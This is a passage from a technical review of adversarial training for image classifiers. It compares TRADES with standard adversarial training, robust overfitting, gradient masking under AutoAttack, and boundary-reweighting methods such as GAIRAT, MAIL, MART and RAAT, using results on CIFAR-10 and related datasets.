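| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Every increase in β improved robust accuracy, but natural accuracy fell more for each point gained. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and reduced natural accuracy by 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 added 1 point and reduced natural accuracy by 2. In that last step, boundary error fell by 3.1 points, but new errors on unmodified images offset two-thirds of that gain. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy only from 99.41%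 to 99.16%.

TRADES was also the basis of the winning defence in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. The task used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The organisers attacked each defence with the five best entries from a parallel contest for attackers, and scored it by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that produced a wrong label. The TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% on this score, which is an estimate of the average distance to the decision boundary.

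The attackers in the contest saw only the predicted labels, which made their task harder than it would have been with access to the network's gradients. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the β = 1 network's accuracy was 49% when the attack used its own gradients and 70.14% when the perturbations were computed on a different network.

### A stronger attack and a better baseline

Croce and Hein tested the released TRADES network (β = 6) with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 53.08%, 3.35 points below the published figure. AutoAttack's version of PGD that targets nine wrong classes in turn reduced accuracy to 53.10% on its own.

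This correction was modest by the standards of the time. Another defence in the same tests fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.00 points, about as much as TRADES, so the gap between the two methods barely changed. The tests also showed no sign of gradient masking in the TRADES network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it with 59.43% accuracy, so the gradient-based attacks were more effective, as expected when gradients are informative.

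*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) posed a more serious challenge to TRADES. Rice and colleagues repeated the standard adversarial training experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. Robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update). It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely behaves this way, and practitioners normally train for as long as they can.

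The remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network as it was when it performed best during training. An adversarially trained network that Rice and colleagues selected this way had a robust accuracy of 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported.

TRADES itself depends on early stopping. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and had dropped to 49.4% by the end of training. The two methods were therefore close both at their peaks and at the end of training. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES in 2019 came from comparing a TRADES network near its peak with a network trained by the other method that was past its peak.

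Results from AutoAttack support this conclusion. The table lists released networks with the robust accuracy their creators reported and the robust accuracy Croce and Hein measured.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

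In this comparison, TRADES shows no lead over early-stopped adversarial training, though the networks differ in more than their training loss.

Rice and colleagues initially used the test images to choose when to stop training, which can inflate the reported accuracy. To check, they held back 1,000 training images and used those to choose instead. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images, so the inflation was slight.

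They also tried other cures for the overfitting. Penalizing large weights did not beat early stopping, and neither did masking out a patch of each training image or blending pairs of images together. A larger network reached a higher peak robust accuracy during training but still overfitted. Only extra images clearly helped. With 500,000 more images labelled by an ordinary classifier, early stopping gave 59.8% robust accuracy on the smaller network.

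### Training images and new images

Yang and colleagues had shown that a robust boundary exists for the CIFAR-10 images, so they asked why training fails to find one that also works for new images. They trained networks with several methods and measured how steeply each network's output changes near test images. Their measure, an empirical version of the local Lipschitz constant, is the average over images x of

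maximum over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f(x) is the list of class scores and a PGD-like search approximates the maximum. The CIFAR-10 results below use a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.031. Gradient regularisation is a method that penalises steep changes in the loss directly.

| Training method | Lipschitz constant | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training minus test |
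|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00 points |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% | 3.94 points |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 49.94 points |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 44.60 points |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 47.67 points |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 42.65 points |

With β = 6, TRADES made the network's scores about 33 times less sensitive to changes in the input than ordinary training did. The largest allowed change to the input could shift the ordinary network's ten scores by a total of up to 13 on average, compared with 0.4 for the TRADES network.

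The distance to the decision boundary depends on both how flat the network's output is and how far the correct class's score leads the others. A network can lower its Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary, just by shrinking all its scores. Gradient regularisation gave nearly the same constant as TRADES with β = 1 but less than half the robust accuracy.

For TRADES with β = 6, robust accuracy was 91.23% on the training images and 48.58% on the test images. Splitting each set into three groups shows where the difference arises.

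| Images | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 1.07% | 15.54% |
| Right, but PGD finds an error within ε | 7.70% | 35.88% |
| Right, and PGD finds no error | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The middle row shows the part of the boundary error that PGD detects. It is nearly five times as large for new images as for training images, and it accounts for 28 of the 43 points of difference. TRADES pushed the boundary away from the data, as its designers intended, but mainly from the training data. The penalty restricts the network's output only inside a small box around each training image. A new image usually lies outside all of these boxes, so the boundary can still pass close to it.

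The training accuracy of about 99% suggests that these networks had trained long enough to overfit, so early stopping would probably have narrowed the difference. Yang and colleagues instead tried dropout (switching off random units during training). With a dropout rate of 20%, the TRADES network (β = 6) changed as follows on CIFAR-10:

- Robust accuracy on test images rose from 48.58% to 52.32%.
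- The difference between training and test images fell from 42.65 to 26.49 points.
- The Lipschitz constant fell from 13.05 to 8.13.
- Natural accuracy was almost unchanged, at 84.69%.

The difference narrowed mostly because robust accuracy fell on training images, which accounted for about 12 of the 16 points. Higher robust accuracy on new images accounted for fewer than 4. On CIFAR-10, dropout did not help standard adversarial training, whose robust accuracy fell slightly from 43.51% to 43.07%. The benefits were larger on SVHN, the house-number photographs, where a dropout rate of 50% raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 54.37% to 62.41% and cut the difference from 33 points to 8.

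Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to be both accurate and robust because they generalise poorly, not because the two goals conflict in the data. The results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN fit that conclusion, though dropout closed only a small part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10.

### When TRADES training goes wrong

All the scores in Yang and colleagues' comparison come from PGD, which sometimes badly overestimates the robustness of networks trained with TRADES. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed between runs. The table compares two of these networks.

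| Run | Natural accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks more robust than the other under PGD but is only half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack reveals the problem. It uses random search, so it should not beat an attack that can follow the gradient, and when it does, the likely cause is gradient masking.

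Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. They ran each setting ten times on CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 unstable | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

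Smaller learning rates helped in some cases. With β = 3 and batches of 128, no runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, while all ten were unstable at 0.05. The number of classes seems to matter too. With batches of 256 on CIFAR-10, only one run in six was unstable at β = 1, and none at β = 3 or 6. The usual CIFAR-10 setting of β = 6 therefore seems fairly safe, and masking is unlikely to explain the 2019 result.

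The penalty appears to be the cause. During unstable periods, the network sometimes labelled perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones. The gradient of the KL term also spiked in certain batches, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Li and colleagues infer that the network overfits to the attack used in training. If the network's output varies so irregularly with the input that PGD gets stuck, PGD finds only small changes in the output, and the measured penalty falls even though the boundary is still close. This diagnosis is plausible but not established, because much of it rests on a single unstable run.

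Early stopping can make matters worse when researchers keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, because this favours checkpoints where masking has inflated that accuracy. Li and colleagues chose their networks this way, as many others do.

Their remedy uses a second measurement, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let x* be the point at which PGD stopped, and g the gradient of the loss there. FOSC is

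maximum over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of (x′ − x*)·g

This is the further rise in the loss that the gradient at x* promises if the attack moves to the best allowed point. A value near zero means that PGD has converged. A large value means that it stopped somewhere the gradient still pointed to a much higher loss, which is typical of a rugged surface. The procedure is as follows:

1. After each pass through the training data, calculate FOSC on held-out images.
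2. If it exceeds a set threshold, do not keep the current network as the best so far.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass.

The noise causes large errors and so large weight updates, which can carry the network out of the rugged region. Li and colleagues got the idea from runs that recovered without help after a sudden dip in accuracy on clean training images.

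On the same random seeds, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0% and lowered it under PGD from 27.6% to 24.5%. Both new figures are close to those of regular runs. The remedy repairs failed runs but does not make good ones more robust. A simpler precaution for anyone using TRADES is to run Square Attack as well as PGD before choosing a network.

### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

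*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the RobustBench leaderboard as of July 2026. The leaderboard listed 98 networks for CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%, about the same as that of the 2019 TRADES network. The most robust, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 by Amini and co-authors, had 93.6% natural accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the 98 dated from after 2024, so progress at the top of the list had stalled.

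The leader has a natural error of 6.4%, compared with 15.1% for the released TRADES network, and a boundary error of 18.3%, compared with 31.8%. For nearly one image in five, the leader classifies the original correctly but an attacker can still push it across the boundary. Its natural accuracy is also 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. Bunzel found that the natural accuracy of robust networks was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

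Robust accuracy is harder to achieve on larger and more varied image collections. The 38 networks listed for CIFAR-100 averaged 32.12% robust accuracy, and the 30 for ImageNet averaged 46.69% with a perturbation budget half as large.

Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, invite outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to individual defences, so that designers cannot simply tune their networks to resist AutoAttack. The leaderboard leaves out defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each image they classify. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the competitive entries on the leaderboard all rely on some form of adversarial training.

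Several networks within five points of the leader use the TRADES loss. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained one with β = 5 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and it reached 74%. Others follow a recipe from Wang and co-authors (2023) that combines TRADES with millions of images from a diffusion model. With that recipe, a wide residual network reached 70.69%, and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached 71.31%.

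Huang and colleagues raised the transformer's score to 72.03%, with a natural accuracy of 95.13%. They added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of each perturbed image towards the diffusion model's.

### How much comes from data and scale

The loss in these recipes has hardly changed since 2019, so it cannot explain a rise from 53% to over 70%, but the amount of training data and the size of the networks have changed greatly. Huang and colleagues collected results at two ℓ∞ budgets, so test images can be sorted by their distance to the boundary. The shares of images within each distance are again lower bounds.

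| Network | Generated images | Wrong without attack | Boundary within 2/255 | Boundary between 2/255 and 8/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 15.4% | 6.0% | 23.3% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 8.9% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 7.6% | 4.1% | 21.1% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 6.8% | 3.5% | 19.0% | 70.7% |

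Robust accuracy rose by 8 points with the first million images, on a network with fewer layers. Most of that gain came from natural error, which fell by 6.5 points, while boundary error fell by 1.6. Later gains came mostly from boundary error, which fell by 5.2 points between the second row and the last, while natural error fell by 2.1.

Longer training accounts for some of the improvement. With one million images, doubling the length of training from 400 to 800 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%. The network with 20 million images trained three times as long as that and gained another 3.4 points, so the effects of more data and longer training cannot be completely separated. The table also has no row that replaces TRADES with standard adversarial training. Given how well early stopping closed the gap between the two methods in 2020, the same data and scale might have helped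 standard adversarial training almost as much.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects more systematically. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images from seven generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula from research on language models:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. E remains even with unlimited parameters and data. In their version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are, so unrealistic images limit robustness no matter how many there are.

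The fit showed that earlier networks had used computation inefficiently. By balancing network size against the amount of data, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation. They set a new record using 300 million generated images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments and assume the training methods of 2024, so a better algorithm could make them obsolete. The evidence is stronger that adding computation to existing methods improves robust accuracy slowly.

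A small human study suggests why the limit might be near 90%. Participants agreed with the original labels only about 90% of the time when shown images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the record network. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the disagreements to images that no longer fit their labels, such as a horse that no longer looks like one. A classifier with human judgement would then score about 90% on this benchmark, some 15 points above the current leader.

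The 90% figure depends on which network the attack targets. Gaziv and co-authors had earlier found that perturbations computed on robust networks fool people more often than those computed on ordinary ones. Still, a change of 8/255 is evidently enough to alter what a person sees in at least some of the small CIFAR-10 images, contrary to the assumption behind the usual budget.

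## Training experiments that treat near-boundary examples differently

If images are vulnerable because they lie near the decision boundary, the training images closest to it might matter most. Several training methods start from this idea. Some give those images more weight in the loss, but others use weaker attacks on them or soften their labels.

In the decomposition of robust error, an image 1/255 from the decision boundary and an image 7/255 from it add the same amount to the boundary error when the budget is 8/255. The closest images therefore don't count for more, even though the boundary would have to shift much farther to make them robust.

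### More weight near the boundary

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a method known as GAIRAT. It estimates how near an image is from κ, the number of attack steps, out of K, at which the network still gets the perturbed image right. In the main experiment, the image's adversarial loss then has the weight

w = (1 + tanh(5 − 10κ/K)) / 2

before the weights in each batch are scaled to a fixed total. With ten steps, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network gets wrong from the start, 0.5 for one that lasts five steps, and 0.00005 for one that survives all ten. Images that resist the attack therefore contribute almost nothing. The weighting starts only partway through training, because distances to the boundary mean little while the network is still poor.

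The GAIRAT paper cites limited network capacity as the reason for this treatment. Networks that easily fit every clean training image still make many errors on perturbed ones, so training should use their capacity where it helps most. As training proceeds, more and more images resist the attack, and the paper argues that these images outweigh the vulnerable ones and cause robust overfitting.

In the first results on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with GAIRAT had 57.81% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training, and lost only 1.2 points of natural accuracy. Adding GAIRAT's weighting to TRADES raised accuracy under PGD from 56.43% to 63.32%. However, a stronger PGD attack with five random starts reduced that gain from 6.9 points to 2.4. The paper also reported that GAIRAT did not resist all other attacks equally well.

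Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the logits by ten inside the attack, which changes the gradients but not the predicted labels. A GAIRAT network's accuracy under attack fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against a network trained with ordinary adversarial training, whose lowest accuracy was 46.73%. GAIRAT was therefore the less robust of the two, but gradient masking had hidden this, even when PGD ran for 200 steps.

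Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, blamed the way GAIRAT measures nearness. A count of steps has only a few possible values and depends on the route the attack takes. One image survived 50 steps of PGD, but a version with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network at the 15th step. Their own method, MAIL, uses the margin m, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, usually on the perturbed image. The weight is

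w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(m − b)))

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and b sets where it falls. They tested one version based on adversarial training and another that weights only the penalty in TRADES. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Natural accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
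| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 48.40% |

GAIRAT beats adversarial training by 6 points under PGD but trails it by nearly 12 under AutoAttack. MAIL with adversarial training also loses its whole lead under AutoAttack. Only MAIL with TRADES keeps its lead, beating plain TRADES by 2.5 points. On a larger network, that lead shrinks to 0.5 points (53.90% against 53.40%), and natural accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

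The successful version also has by far the mildest weighting. With its settings, the largest possible weight is 7.4 times the smallest, compared with about 22,000 times for GAIRAT and over three million times for MAIL with adversarial training. Some of its remaining gain may come from a stronger overall penalty. The weights average 1, but images whose outputs the attack changes most tend to get larger weights, so the total penalty rises, as it would with a larger β.

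### Gentler treatment near the boundary

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue that the right budget differs between images, and they set each image's budget to its current distance from the boundary. They show that reducing the loss at the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification pushes the boundary away from the image. Training therefore perturbs an image 1/255 from the boundary by about 1/255 at first, and by more as the boundary moves away.

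HAT, a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, adds a third term to the TRADES loss. According to *HALO* (2025), if δ is the perturbation that the attack finds for an image x, HAT also trains on a "helper" image x + 2δ, labelled with whatever an ordinary, non-robust network predicts for x + δ. The helper can lie up to twice the perturbation budget from x. When its label differs from that of x, it discourages the network from extending x's class that far. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) says that HAT is meant to prevent excessive margins. Later papers group HAT with methods that treat near-boundary images more leniently, but it keeps the full TRADES perturbation and adds helpers for images at any distance from the boundary.

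Dong and co-authors applied temporal ensembling (TE) to adversarial training. TE changes the target instead of the perturbation. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each perturbed image and penalises the network for departing from it. The motivation is that a label giving one class 100% probability may be wrong for some perturbed copies of an image near the boundary. A network that tries to fit such labels may memorise them, which makes its boundary more complicated.

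*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) includes AutoAttack results for many methods on CIFAR-10. The table combines some of these with results for HAT from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023). The small networks are two versions of ResNet-18, and the large one is WideResNet-34-10. The baseline is adversarial training with weights averaged over the course of training.

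| Method | Small, natural | Small, AutoAttack | Large, natural | Large, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.50% | 49.89% | 87.66% | 52.65% |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% | 87.80% | 43.10% |
| HAT | 84.90% | 49.08% | 86.12% | 51.75% |
| TE | 82.04% | 50.12% | 85.97% | 52.88% |

MMA has slightly higher natural accuracy than the baseline but is far less robust. HAT and TE come within one percentage point of the baseline's robust accuracy but don't consistently improve natural accuracy. Differences this small mean little because the figures come from several papers with different training settings.

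HAT has some independent support as an addition to other methods. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) added helper examples to existing remedies for robust overfitting and reported higher natural accuracy with no loss of robust accuracy.

### Misclassified images

MART, by Wang and co-authors (2020), separates images by whether the network classifies them correctly without an attack. Its loss, given in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, is

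−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − q(x′)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here x′ is the perturbed image, p_y is the probability of the correct class, and q is the probability of the most likely wrong class. The first two terms train the network to classify the perturbed image correctly by a wide margin. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by a factor that depends on the clean image. The factor is 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 when that probability is 0.2.

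MART is based on the observation that misclassified and correctly classified images affect robustness differently. It also trains the model to assign the correct label to the perturbed image, which counteracts the TRADES penalty's tendency to reinforce mistakes.

The gains shrank under stronger attacks here too. In the comparison by Qizhou Wang and colleagues, MART beat TRADES on both networks under PGD, but under AutoAttack it was only 0.3 points ahead on ResNet-18 and 2 points behind on the larger network.

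### Removing the perturbations

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested directly how much the perturbations on near-boundary images contribute. In April 2026 they reported the following experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

1. Train a baseline for 100 passes through the data with standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255, but leave misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does.
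2. Call a correctly classified image near-boundary if an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, can fool the network.
3. Cut the perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero, and keep full perturbations on the other correctly classified images.
4. Do the reverse, cutting the perturbations on the other images and keeping them on the near-boundary ones.

Cutting the perturbations on near-boundary images had almost no effect on robust accuracy. Natural accuracy improved when these images kept a small perturbation. Cutting the perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The paper plots these results as curves and does not state the size of each effect.

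Yanyun Wang and colleagues conclude that full perturbations on near-boundary images mostly act as noise. They think the network learns no general pattern from these perturbations, and that its boundary becomes more complicated for no benefit.

A simpler explanation is that the near-boundary group may be small. In one of the networks that Huang and colleagues compared, only 6.0% of test images were correctly classified and within 2/255 of the boundary, so even fewer were within 0.8/255. If the share is similar here, step 3 changes the treatment of a few per cent of the images, while step 4 changes it for most. A fairer test, which the paper does not describe, would remove the perturbations from an equally small random group of the other images. If that also left robustness unchanged, the result would reflect the group's size rather than its nearness to the boundary.

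The experiment also does not show whether images on the wrong side of the boundary matter. The baseline never perturbs them, whereas GAIRAT gives them the largest weights and MART the strongest penalty.

Even with these limits, the result counts against the idea that robustness comes mainly from training on the images nearest the boundary. It does not refute the decomposition, in which "near" means within the full perturbation budget rather than a tenth of it. Nearly every image that an ordinary network classifies correctly lies within 8/255 of its boundary, and that would include most of the images Yanyun Wang and colleagues place in the other group. Those images are farther from the baseline network's boundary because it trained on perturbed versions of them, and they lose much of that distance when the network trains without those perturbations.

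### The method built on the experiment

Yanyun Wang and colleagues turned the finding into a training method, RAAT. At each step, it checks again which correctly classified images are near the boundary and limits their perturbations to a tenth of the budget. An image that moves away from the boundary is then perturbed with the full budget.

RAAT also adds a consistency penalty. It makes two randomly altered versions of an image, such as by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked versions and penalises the network if its output for the blend differs from its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages of three runs.

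| Method | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, natural | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

On ResNet-18, RAAT beats adversarial training by 0.8 points in natural accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Its advantage over TRADES is mostly in natural accuracy, and the two are within about 0.3 points under AutoAttack. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65% and natural accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%.

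These gains come from two changes made together. Each change also improved both natural and robust accuracy on its own. This is somewhat at odds with the first experiment, in which gentler perturbations had almost no effect on robustness.

### Failures with small changes in output

In August 2025, Wang and Liu measured how much an attack changes a network's logits, using the mean squared difference between the logits for the clean and perturbed images. They compared images on which the attack succeeded with images on which it failed, again using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18.

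Under random noise, an ordinary network's logits changed more on the images it got wrong than on those it got right, as expected. The same was true of a network trained with random noise. But after adversarial training, under a 20-step PGD attack, the logits changed less on the images where the attack fooled the network than on those where it failed.

Wang and Liu infer that the network has already learned to keep its output steady on the hard images, perhaps too well, and that the remaining problem is where the boundary lies. The measurement shows that a steady output is not enough. An attack that cuts the correct class's lead by 3 doesn't change the answer if the lead was 5, but a cut of only 1.5 changes it if the lead was 1.

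The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the network has learned these images too well. Images with a small lead fail after small changes, so they would tend to show this pattern however well the network had learned them. The failures also include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which need no change to fail. Judging by the accuracies reported for standard adversarial training, these make up about a third of the failures.

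Their method, RPAT, keeps the full perturbation on every image. It adds a penalty when the logits change by different amounts over the first and second halves of the path from the clean image to the perturbed one. Adding RPAT to adversarial training on ResNet-18 raised natural accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%. Adding it to TRADES lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.62% to 47.47%.

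RAAT and RPAT start from the same baseline figures, so their results are easy to compare. RPAT matches RAAT's robust accuracy (48.00% against 47.94%) without treating near-boundary images differently, so a robustness gain of this size does not require gentler perturbations near the boundary. RAAT's natural accuracy is half a percentage point higher.

### Threshold, dataset and network size

The near-boundary result cannot hold at every threshold. If the threshold were the full budget, nearly all correctly classified images would fall within it early in training. Leaving them unperturbed would amount to ordinary training, which gives almost no robustness. The perturbations must therefore start to matter at some threshold between a tenth of the budget and all of it. Yanyun Wang and colleagues found that RAAT's performance depends on the threshold, and they suggest tuning it for datasets with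 different numbers of classes.

They ran the experiment only on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. RAAT's results on other datasets are indirect evidence, because RAAT includes the consistency penalty. The table gives RAAT's gain over adversarial training in percentage points.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, natural | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
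| CIFAR-10 | +0.77 | +1.20 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.97 | +0.63 | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +0.45 | +0.81 | +1.53 | +1.30 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the gain in natural accuracy disappears with the larger network, but on Tiny ImageNet the larger network gains more. Network size alone therefore does not explain the pattern, although the CIFAR results would fit the idea that training on difficult perturbed images lowers natural accuracy most in small networks.

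Yanyun Wang is the first author of both the 2025 and the 2026 papers, so neither independently replicates the other. An earlier test by a different group, in the GAIRAT paper, is consistent with their findings. The group replaced MART's weights on the KL penalty with weights based on nearness to the boundary, and the results barely changed. That test used PGD rather than AutoAttack, and it changed the weight of a penalty rather than the size of the perturbations.
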